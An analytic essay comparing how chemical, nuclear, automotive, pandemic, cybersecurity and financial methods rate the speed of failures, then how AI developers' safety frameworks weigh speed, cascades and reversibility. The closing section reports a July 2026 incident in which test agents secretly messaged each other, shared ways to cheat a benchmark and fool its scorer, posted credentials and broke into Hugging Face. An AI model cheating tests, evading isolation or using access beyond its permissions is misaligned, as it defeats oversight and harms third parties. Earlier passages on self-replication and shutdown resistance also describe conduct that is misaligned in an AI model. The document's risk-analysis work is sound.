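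In *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report from Purdue University, Prach and Zhao applied the classes to the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida, which killed four people. The reactor exploded ten minutes after its cooling failed. They put the process in class 5, so the method would have flagged it, though they already knew the outcome. Neither they nor Stoessel compare accident rates at plants that use the method with rates at plants that don't.

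The method also has technical gaps. Some reactions give off gas that can burst a vessel before the liquid boils, and a sequence of reactions is harder to classify than a single one. The standards body ASTM includes the time a reaction takes to reach its fastest rate in a set of hazard measures, but warns users not to predict actual performance from them. That warning matters less for ranking, because an assessor only needs to know which of two processes leaves less time.

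### Nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators address self-reinforcing power surges through a design requirement. In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms, and "reactivity" describes how strongly this chain reaction tends to grow. Criterion 11 of the federal design rules, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, requires the reactor's immediate, built-in feedback during power operation to have a net effect that "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity". *Appendix A to Part 50* of the regulations still listed the criterion in August 2026.

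Most American reactors meet this requirement partly through their cooling water, which also slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. If power jumps, two effects reduce it without any action by a pump or operator. The water gets hotter and less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons, and the hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons almost immediately.

Designers must show, in effect, that the loop gain is negative. The test is pass/fail, so it doesn't produce a score to multiply by likelihood or severity.

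In the Chernobyl reactor, feedback from the cooling water worked the opposite way. Blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbed them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so power rose and made more steam. Other effects outweighed this loop at full power but not at low power, and operators were running the reactor at low power during a safety test on 26 April 1986. When they pressed the shutdown button, graphite sections on the control rods at first added reactivity at the bottom of the core. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

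The rods needed about 18 seconds to go in fully, far longer than the surge took. Engineers later changed the fuel and added neutron absorbers in reactors of the same type, which weakened the steam loop and so slowed this kind of failure. They also cut the rods' travel time to about 12 seconds. Weakening the loop was surely more important, since even 12 seconds would have been too slow in 1986.

Chernobyl is strong evidence that such loops are dangerous, but it can't show how many accidents Criterion 11 has prevented. The rule also covers only one kind of failure. At Three Mile Island the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the core still melted, because radioactive material keeps producing heat after a shutdown.

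Criterion 12, which concerns swings in power, is more lenient. Designers can either make dangerous swings impossible or ensure that operators can reliably detect and suppress them. Swings caused by xenon gas building up and decaying in the fuel take about a day, so it is reasonable to rely on people and instruments to handle them.

### Cars

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, includes the driver's ability to respond. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

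- **Severity** is how badly the hazard could injure people.
- **Exposure** is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** is how likely a typical driver is to avoid the harm.

The result is a safety level from A to D, where D demands the most protection, or "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* explains that a speedometer that shows zero when the car starts might rate QM, because the driver can easily notice it and drive carefully or call a tow truck. Brakes that fail at high speed might rate D. How fast a failure becomes dangerous therefore affects the rating indirectly, because a driver with less time to react has less control over the outcome.

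The scales are less arbitrary than most 1 to 5 ratings. In the standard's guidance, the top exposure band covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, the next 1% to 10%, and the one below that less than 1%. Controllability bands depend on whether at least 99% or 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The table for combining the ratings gives the same results as adding them. Adding makes sense when bands differ by roughly a factor of ten, but the severity classes describe injuries and have no such fixed ratio.

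A separate quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, sets the deadline for safeguards. It is the time between a fault and the earliest dangerous event the fault could cause if no safeguard acted. ISO (2018) has a section on it in its guidelines to the standard. Suppose a faulty motor controller makes a car accelerate, and engineers calculate that this becomes dangerous after 300 milliseconds. A monitor that needs 100 milliseconds to cut the power is fast enough if it checks every 50 milliseconds, because it will act within 150, but too slow if it checks every 250, because it could take 350.

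Engineers use the safety level to decide how rigorous a safeguard has to be and the interval to decide how fast it has to be. The interval doesn't affect how hazards are ranked. A developer with good data on speed could likewise use it to decide how fast safeguards have to be, without changing the ranking.

The method works less well for faults that affect many cars. Its severity classes describe injuries in one dangerous event, so a braking fault that reaches 100,000 cars through a software update gets no higher severity than the same fault in one car. National accident figures are a poor test of the standard, because cars and roads have become safer for many other reasons.

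### Pandemics

American health officials use the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework to judge a new flu virus by how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people. The two factors together guide which actions the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, according to its page on the framework.

Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013), in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, built scales for transmissibility and clinical severity from records of past flu. Transmissibility runs from 1 to 5, where a reproduction number of up to 1.1 scores 1 and 1.8 or more scores 5. Other measures, such as the share of a community that falls ill, have their own scales, and officials take the median of the scores. Clinical severity runs from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning more than 1% of patients die.

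Total harm depends on both axes, since expected deaths equal the population times the share who fall ill times the share of those who die. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, about 20% of Americans fell ill and about 0.02% of those died, or roughly 12,000 people in a population of 309 million. If the virus had spread as widely but killed 1% of patients, more than 600,000 people would have died. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity, while the 1918 pandemic was near the top of both scales.

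Spread alone would have been a bad guide to which age groups were in most danger in 2009, as figures from Reed and colleagues show:

| Age group | Share who fell ill | Deaths per 100,000 patients | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 18** | 26% | 5 | 1.3 |
| **Over 65** | 15% | 180 | 27 |

Children scored 5 for transmissibility and older people only 2, but older people died at about 20 times the rate.

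Early data can also mislead officials. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, 0.3% of confirmed patients died, about ten times the later estimate of the death rate, because doctors were more likely to identify severe cases. The early figure would have scored 5 on the seven-point scale, while the corrected one scores 2. Reed and colleagues therefore first use a cruder scale with two bands per axis. It divides death rates at 1%, which puts both estimates in the lower band.

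Even the crude version can help officials choose a response. If the virus spreads widely but is no more severe than ordinary flu, they may try to slow transmission and prepare for school and workplace absences. If it is severe, early treatment for everyone who gets sick becomes more important.

The framework does not measure speed directly. Two viruses with the same reproduction number get the same score on that measure even if one takes two days to pass from person to person and the other takes a week. It also does not record how quickly officials could respond. Reed and colleagues drew their scales from the same history they then plotted, so the sensible placing of the 1918 and 2009 pandemics illustrates the framework more than it tests it.

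### Software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks whether attackers could automate the use of a software flaw. The question is part of a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps government bodies and infrastructure operators decide which flaws to fix first.

In its guide to the tree, CISA (2022) divides an attack into finding a vulnerable system, preparing the attack, delivering it and breaking in. If attackers can reliably automate all four steps, the flaw is "automatable". Analysts can also ask what would stop someone from writing a worm, a program that uses the flaw to copy itself from one machine to the next. One effective barrier, such as a required login, is enough for a "no". But if another common flaw lets attackers get past the login, it no longer counts as a barrier.

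The other questions are whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives an attacker, and how important the affected system is to an organisation's work and to public well-being. There are four possible priorities. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for the second. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means as soon as possible. This is the part of the tree for a flaw that attackers are already using and that gives them partial control:

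| Importance of the system | Not automatable | Automatable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Track | Attend |
| **Medium** | Track | Attend |
| **High** | Attend | Act |

The tree's other questions have 18 possible combinations of answers. Changing "automatable" from no to yes raises the priority in eight of them and never lowers it. Five of those eight are among the six combinations in which attacks are already happening. Without current attacks, an automatable flaw in a system of low importance stays at "Track", so the tree doesn't put a harmless flaw first just because it could spread fast.

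SSVC assigns an agreed priority to each combination of answers, so it doesn't multiply ordinal ratings either. The 36 combinations share only four priorities, and many flaws will tie. CISA offers no "unknown" answer and has analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. Those assumptions could quickly become wrong when attackers' abilities change. For example, one of the guide's reasons for answering "no" to whether an attack can be automated is that preparing it may need human direction for each target. Capable AI agents make this a weaker barrier than it was in 2022.

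Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which introduced SSVC, called it testable but left further tests of its decision trees for future work. A good test would compare how many attacks organisations avoided with SSVC and with older severity scores, for the same amount of patching.

### Financial markets

Trading halts slow a failure so people and programs have time to respond. The best-known example is from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

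A fund manager used an algorithm to sell E-Minis, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then sold them on. Their sales increased the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

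A simplified calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. For each one sold, the algorithm then sells another 0.09 × 5, or 0.45, contracts in the next minute. This loop gain of 0.45 raises total selling to about 1.8 times the original amount. If each contract changes hands more than eleven times, the gain exceeds 1 and selling accelerates until the order runs out or something interrupts it.

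FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Long-term sellers as a group sold about 80,000, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to rise.

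CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave buyers time to enter orders and led to the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its account, because the recovery began while the fund's algorithm was still selling, which it did until 2:51. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to make a decision but very long for a trading program.

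The pause fixed only part of the problem. The futures industry association FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before the crash. According to FOW, a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about 2:45, as the E-Mini market was starting to recover. Some shares traded for as little as a penny. The pause in one market therefore did not protect others connected to it.

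In June 2010 regulators approved a rule requiring exchanges across the country to stop trading an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, CNNMoney (2010) reported. The trigger is a speed in ordinary units, and exchanges can apply it without knowing what caused the move.

One successful pause is weak evidence for halts in general, because we can't know what would have happened without it. Halts can also create their own feedback loop if traders rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within four trading days, after falling prices had twice closed the market early. Critics blamed this kind of rush.

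### Speed ratings in company risk registers

Many companies keep a register of their main risks, and some add a rating for "risk velocity" or "speed of onset". Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, describe how to do this in a guide from the consultancy Deloitte for COSO, an American body that publishes advice on risk management. They define speed of onset as the time between an event and the moment the company first feels its effects:

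| Rating | Time until the first effects |
|---|---|
| **5** | Little or no warning, instantaneous |
| **4** | Days to a few weeks |
| **3** | A few months |
| **2** | Several months |
| **1** | A year or more |

The scale has no level for events that take minutes or hours. The T2 explosion took ten minutes, while the acetone process leaves more than a day to respond. These are very different problems for a plant manager, but an assessor would have to choose between 5 and 4 for both. The difference between "a few months" and "several months" is also hard to apply consistently. Like NVIDIA's onset score, the scale doesn't measure later growth.

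Other auditors define velocity differently. Internal Auditor's *The Velocity of Risk* defines it as the "speed or ferocity" of events. Ferocity sounds a lot like severity, so an assessor who scores both velocity and severity could easily count the same harm twice.

Curtis and Carey say that ratings are labels and unsuitable for calculation, although they acknowledge that some companies multiply them anyway. In their example, a company plots 60 risks by impact and likelihood and shows speed by the size of each dot. The company can then adjust the order of the risks to account for speed and other considerations.

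But the guide has no rule for how large the adjustment should be. In its example, supply chain disruption and the arrival of substitute products are both among the twelve top risks and have similar ratings for impact and likelihood, but the first scores 4 for speed and the second scores 1. Under the guide, one board could leave them next to each other while another could move substitute products to the bottom of the twelve.

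Curtis and Carey also rate vulnerability, which covers contingency plans and the ability to adapt. This is useful because a company that has rehearsed its response can cope with a faster event. But the rating isn't in hours or days, so a company can't directly compare how fast an event arrives with how fast it can react. Curtis and Carey argue that unlikely events often happen "with astonishing speed", which may be true. They offer no data on whether companies that rate speed lose less money.

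### What the stronger methods share

The more convincing methods start from something a second assessor could measure or check. Two chemists with the same sample should get similar figures for its heat output, and two security analysts can at least argue about a specific barrier to a worm. Two assessors who rated a risk's velocity 3 and 4 would have much less to discuss.

These industries also compare the speed of a failure with a response time, or choose a design that needs no response. Car engineers make the comparison most directly, in milliseconds. The 8-hour and 24-hour limits for reactors are cruder, because a remote plant at night may need longer to respond than a well-staffed one. The pandemic framework and SSVC are the weakest at this comparison, because they help officials identify which threats could spread but not judge whether anyone could stop them in time.

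Finally, none of these industries ranks dangers by speed alone, because every method that produces a ranking also includes harm. Stoessel's method starts with the possible temperature rise. If that rise is small and there is no pressure, the process needs no further study, however fast it reacts. Flu planners score deaths per patient on a separate axis, and SSVC includes the importance of the system.

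Criterion 11 and trading halts are a different kind of precedent because they don't rank anything. They are good reasons to remove a dangerous loop or add a pause, but they aren't evidence that a speed rating would rank failures better.

All of these methods also depend on a familiar scenario. Engineers have studied cooling failures for decades, and the same equations describe the heat every time. A new kind of AI failure has no such history, so an AI developer could copy Stoessel's matrix and still have no reliable number to put in it.

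### When slow harm is worse

Speed ratings usually treat slow risks as less urgent, but a long delay can make a risk more dangerous. The German researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn included delay among eight criteria for evaluating risks in *Prometheus unbound* (1999). Probability and potential damage are on their list, and so are these:

- **Persistence:** how long the damage lasts
- **Irreversibility:** whether anyone can restore the earlier situation
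- **Delay effects:** how much time passes between the first event and the damage

The remaining criteria are uncertainty, geographical spread, and the potential to cause social conflict.

The gases that damaged the ozone layer show why delay matters. They would score 1, the lowest speed, on Curtis and Carey's scale, but the response time was even longer than the doubling time. Manufacturers sold growing amounts of the gases for decades before scientists found the harm, and the gases already in the air stayed there for decades more.

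Klinke and Renn look for risks that are extreme on at least one of the eight criteria and sort these into six types, each with its own strategy. Because they don't add up the criteria, a delayed risk doesn't lose points for being slow. They reduced the many possible combinations to six partly because some criteria tend to occur together.

The approach is better for choosing a response than for ranking failures, because it doesn't establish whether a persistent risk should rank above an irreversible one. But reversibility accounts for how much harm remains after a failure stops, which growth rates leave out. The airline can delete a wrong fare rule and refund the customers who overpaid, but a refund does little for someone who missed a funeral because the quoted fare was too high.

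## Which AI developers and regulators already consider speed, cascades or reversibility?

OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, NVIDIA and the European Commission all consider how fast a harm arrives, how far it spreads or whether anyone can undo it. Among them, only NVIDIA includes speed in a score that ranks failures. The others use these properties mainly to choose which risks to study, decide how carefully to guard a model, or set the point at which a developer has to do more.

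A company that uses speed to decide which failures go on its list can leave a slow failure off entirely. If it uses speed only to rank them, a slow failure that gets too few points drops a few places, and someone may still address it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling abilities of its models that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tests for the abilities that worry it most, which it calls Tracked Categories. The 2025 version has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

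- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for abilities closely tied to the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** without advanced AI, nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
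- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

A harm can meet the last criterion by being either sudden or irremediable, and it doesn't have to be both. An engineered epidemic would take weeks or months to kill most of its victims, so it probably qualifies as irremediable rather than sudden. OpenAI describes self-improvement as "potentially irremediable."

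Combining speed with the possibility of a remedy makes sense, because the damage from a growing failure depends on how fast people can respond. But the criterion doesn't specify how many hours count as immediate or how expensive a remedy can be before it stops being feasible, so two assessors could disagree about the same risk.

That judgement matters because a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. An ability that OpenAI doesn't track could not have triggered the same response, whatever the test results.

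One of the untracked abilities is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires the resources to keep running. It is among the clearest examples of a failure that could feed on itself, since every copy could make more copies. OpenAI puts it in a second group, Research Categories, because its account of how replication would lead to severe harm is "not yet sufficiently mature". A capacity for self-reinforcement therefore isn't enough to get a risk onto OpenAI's main list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that models were already close to replicating themselves and that OpenAI should track the ability now.

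### Meta's version of the test

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still requires an outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable, as well as plausible, catastrophic and net new. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and deals with those through other safety processes.

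Suppose one misuse of AI would kill 5,000 people in a day. Another would kill 500,000 over ten years, but known countermeasures could save nine in ten of them. Even with the countermeasures, the second would kill 50,000 people, ten times as many as the first. It could still fall outside Meta's framework because it is gradual and partly remediable. Meta could reasonably answer that governments and other companies would have time to act against a slow disaster, but that time only helps if they use it.

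The criterion also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Meta's catastrophic outcomes include large-scale scams such as "pig butchering", in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before taking their money. These losses build up one victim at a time. Presumably the scams qualify because victims seldom get their money back. By that reasoning, a campaign of lies that changed an election result could also qualify, since countries seldom rerun elections.

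### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion?

The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version removed persuasion, which is now neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

It is tempting to conclude that persuasion failed the speed test, but OpenAI has not said so. Its explanation makes three points:

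1. OpenAI already bans the use of its products for political manipulation.
2. Many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.
3. The framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion".

The third point uses the definition that refers to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The change log and OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), both list the same other ways OpenAI will handle persuasion, such as through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Neither document connects persuasion with the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

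That connection comes from thezvi, who searched the rules and found no other technical ground for excluding persuasion. The inference is reasonable because "criteria" could include the fifth one. But OpenAI's sentence refers directly to severity, and it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot. The documents support severity as the reason at least as much as speed, and they don't show which criterion was decisive.

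Another objection in the same post is that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that nothing was wrong, so they would never use the remedies available to them. The failure would itself lengthen the response time. This seems right for a model that could convince almost anyone of anything, but it is less convincing for ordinary propaganda, which leaves plenty of opponents and journalists unpersuaded.

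OpenAI was typical in leaving persuasion out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists persuasion or manipulation as a covered threat for only two of them, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.

The topic has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, and the framework covers "harmful manipulation". But OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the other three categories in the document. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

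This newer document has no speed criterion, but its definition of severe harm may still favour sudden events. One of its thresholds is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". A thousand separate scams that cost $2 million each would total $2 billion without clearly meeting this threshold. The threshold is only an example of severe harm, so OpenAI could count the scams anyway.

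### The European Union's list of characteristics

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most complete list of these properties. It appears in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted for makers of the most advanced models. The chapter has six "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk, including these three:

- **High velocity:** the risk can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than people can put mitigations in place.
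- **Compounding or cascading:** it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the changes it causes are permanent, or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

The other three concern risks that grow with a model's abilities, risks that grow with the number of people it reaches, and risks in which a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

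Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if its impact can propagate "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model's maker to the companies that build products on it. The Code therefore treats this ability to spread as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. Speed is not essential, so a slow risk can still be systemic.

If many hospitals used AI agents built on the same model, the agents could all make the same mistake when ordering medicines. The model's maker would first list this as a possible risk, then consider the Code's characteristics. The agents would place orders within minutes, and a shortage at one hospital could lead others to stockpile, so the risk would be fast and could cascade. That would be a good reason to classify it as systemic. The Code doesn't weight the characteristics or require a minimum number of them, so another company might reach a different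 conclusion.

This process does not apply to weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, because every provider has to assess those four risks. Manipulation is therefore on the European list no matter how slowly its harm develops.

Once a provider has identified a risk, it estimates the risk's probability and severity, and it may use a risk matrix to do so. Under an introductory clause, anyone unsure how to read the appendix should interpret it in light of probability, severity and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Officially, then, providers use velocity and cascades to help decide which risks to study, and probability and severity to describe how large those risks are.

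The separation isn't complete, because providers must take into account the information they gathered while identifying a risk when they estimate it. A provider that has described the medicine error as fast and cascading should not estimate its severity as if the error would stop at one hospital. This resembles the most conservative proposal for changing rankings. The Code leaves the method to the provider, so a careless one could still write "unlikely" and "high" without calculating how far the error would spread.

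### NVIDIA's formula

NVIDIA does use speed to rank. The formula from Simkin and colleagues is frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), with these values:

| Part | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Very low (1) | Low (2) or medium (3) | High (4) |
| **Duration** | Transient (0.5) | Intermittent (1) | Permanent (2) |
| **Speed of onset** | Gradual (0.5) | Rapid (1) | Instantaneous (2) |
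| **Detectability** | Easy to detect (0.5) | Hard to detect (1) | Latent (2) |
| **Predictability** | Localized (0.5) | Uniform (1) | Random (2) |

The scores run from 1 to 64. Severity is duration plus speed of onset, and neither measures how much harm a failure does. A system that slowly and permanently corrupts a hospital's patient records gets 2 + 0.5, or 2.5, for severity. A screen that suddenly goes blank for a second gets 0.5 + 2, which is also 2.5. If the screen fails more often and everything else is equal, its failure ranks above the corrupted records.

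The formula also can't distinguish failures by size. An airline agent that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's seat preference gets the same severity score, 4, as one that deletes every booking.

NVIDIA does consider the amount of harm earlier in its process, when it assigns each model to one of five risk classes based on the model's use, abilities and autonomy. A model for healthcare gets a higher class than one for retail. But every hazard in a model shares that model's class, so the class can't help the assessor rank those hazards.

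Simkin and colleagues argue that comparing models and types of risk is more informative than knowing the exact size of one risk. That is a sensible goal, but people need at least a rough idea of how much damage each risk would do to make the comparison, so leaving out the amount of harm is a serious fault.

Their worked example contains a smaller error. It gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards, but the formula cannot produce 49. With the highest frequency, 4, the two sums in brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, and no pair of their possible values (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4) does. With a frequency of 3 or lower, the sums would have to multiply to more than 16, their maximum. The nearest possible scores below and above 49 are 48 and 64.

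The example is part of a template, so 49 may be only a placeholder. The listed safeguards could lower a score of 48 to the later score of 5. Blocking toxic prompts could cut frequency from 4 to 1, limiting how fast people can use the model could cut speed of onset from 2 to 0.5, and a watermark could cut detectability from 2 to 1. If the harm is permanent and predictability stays at 1, the result is 1 × 2.5 × 2, or 5.

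The second safeguard, a usage limit, mainly helps by reducing how much disinformation each person can produce. The formula doesn't include the amount, so NVIDIA has to record this benefit as a slower onset.

### Speed as a reason for stronger protection

Google uses speed to help decide how well developers should guard a model against theft. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. The levels follow a scale from the think tank RAND, and higher ones should stop more capable thieves:

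| Ability | Recommended level | Part of Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping to make weapons of mass destruction** | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to steal it |
| **Helping with major cyberattacks** | 2+ | Automated defences and society could adapt |
| **Manipulating people on a large scale** | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
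| **Speeding up AI research** | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
| **Automating AI research** | 4 | A thief could reach much greater abilities in a short time |

Google gives the "lower velocity" of manipulation as a reason against security measures that would slow innovation. It could be right, but manipulation got the same security level as weapons and cyberattacks, so the levels don't show how much weight Google gave to speed. Speed seems to matter more for the highest level, where fast growth in a thief's abilities is a central reason.

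Google uses speed more cautiously than NVIDIA does, because it gives its reasons in words instead of multiplying numbers. Severity still comes first. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", and the first three entries in the table apply only when a model adds to expected harm "at severe scale".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems capable of sabotage that would irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by tampering with the training of a successor model. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices.

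That definition is practical because it replaces a vague question about permanence with one about detection. If engineers find the tampering in time, they can retrain the successor. But detection isn't always enough. If a model published its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), everyone might know within an hour and still be unable to get all the copies back.

### Can testing keep up?

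Google, Anthropic and Meta also compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of their own checks. This resembles comparing a failure's doubling time with the response time, but it measures growth in a model's ability rather than in the harm it has done.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task doubles every three months and Google tests it every six months. The score could quadruple between tests, so the alert would have to be at a quarter of the critical score. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

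Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, partly because other threats could then develop very quickly. At that rate, 30 days would bring as much progress as 60 days did before, so a fixed deadline would be less strict in effect.

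Meta treats new AI abilities emerging faster than it can evaluate them as a danger in itself, and includes this among its scenarios for losing control of AI. The scenario is part of a broader outcome, losing the ability to assess a model's safety before release. Meta expects that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people could not regain control.

None of these comparisons ranks failures. They are better suited to setting a testing schedule, because a developer can count the days between tests and has at least some data on how fast scores are rising.

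### How hard is the harm to stop?

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes closer to rating response directly. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It compared them by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

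Apollo then divided the scenarios into three groups. "Deviation" covers events that fall short of the economic threshold American agencies use for national emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Persistence is a useful addition because it depends on what people can do as well as on how the failure behaves. For example, the airline's wrong fare rule becomes more persistent once the agents have saved copies of it.

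Persistence is also different from irreversibility. An explosion is over in a second, so there is nothing left to interrupt, but the deaths it causes can't be reversed. Apollo's three groups fit such events badly. An AI system that killed thousands of people in a minute and then stopped would be too severe for "deviation", but it wouldn't be hard to contain in the way that "bounded" loss of control is. The groups work best when severity and persistence rise together. Apollo presents them as approximate and intends them as a vocabulary for policymakers, so they shouldn't serve as a scoring system.

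Apollo also recommends checking, before deploying an AI model, whether a failure could cascade through connected systems. The result guides decisions about what the model may do. If the airline found that a bad memory entry would reach every agent, it could take away most agents' permission to write to the memory, without scoring the cascade.

### Scoring the failures of agents

Security engineers use "blast radius" for the amount of damage that one compromised part of a system could do. The rating for scope of harm in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* measures nearly the same thing. A developer can often estimate the blast radius by counting the people who could be affected. If the airline's agents serve 50,000 customers and every agent reads the shared memory, a wrong fare rule could affect all 50,000.

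That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't indicate how soon a failure would reach it. It is a good estimate of the damage if staff respond slowly. But if the error doubles every hour and staff stop it after four hours, only about 16 customers get a wrong answer, and ranking by blast radius would greatly exaggerate the risk.

The security nonprofit OWASP has drafted a scoring system for AI agents that starts with the usual severity score for a software flaw and then accounts for features that could amplify the damage, such as autonomy, memory and contact with other agents. This should help a developer compare the same flaw in two agents. It is probably less helpful for ranking the flaws within one agent, because they share most of those features.

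SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores AI developers themselves on how well they identify, analyse and treat risks, and how well they govern the process. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't measure whether a speed criterion picks out the right risks. Testing that would mean comparing the harms a framework tracked with those it screened out, but most of the disasters these frameworks describe have never happened.

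## Do failures spread and reinforce themselves among AI agents?

Failures have spread among AI agents on a large scale at least once. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and shared methods of cheating on a test. About 700 of them then attacked another company. Parts of the record are detailed enough to follow hour by hour. But most of these agents ran on the same model and many had the same problem, so some of the apparent spread may be agents reacting independently to the same thing.

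### The July 2026 incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and each was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

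Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same store of software packages, and left a request for ideas there. Other agents found the request and replied. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

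The agents found a general way of cheating in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). The method gave them the right answer to any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

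Some agents tried to get clues about the scorer from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One posted working login credentials on 10 July. Early on 11 July, agents shared an intrusion method that worked, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

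### Can anyone calculate a doubling time?

The investigators give the number of agents on the board at a few points, which is enough for rough averages:

| Period | Agents on the board | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| **First 3 hours** | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| **Next 3 hours** | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| **Until the end of 13 July** | 76 to about 1,200 | About 29 hours |

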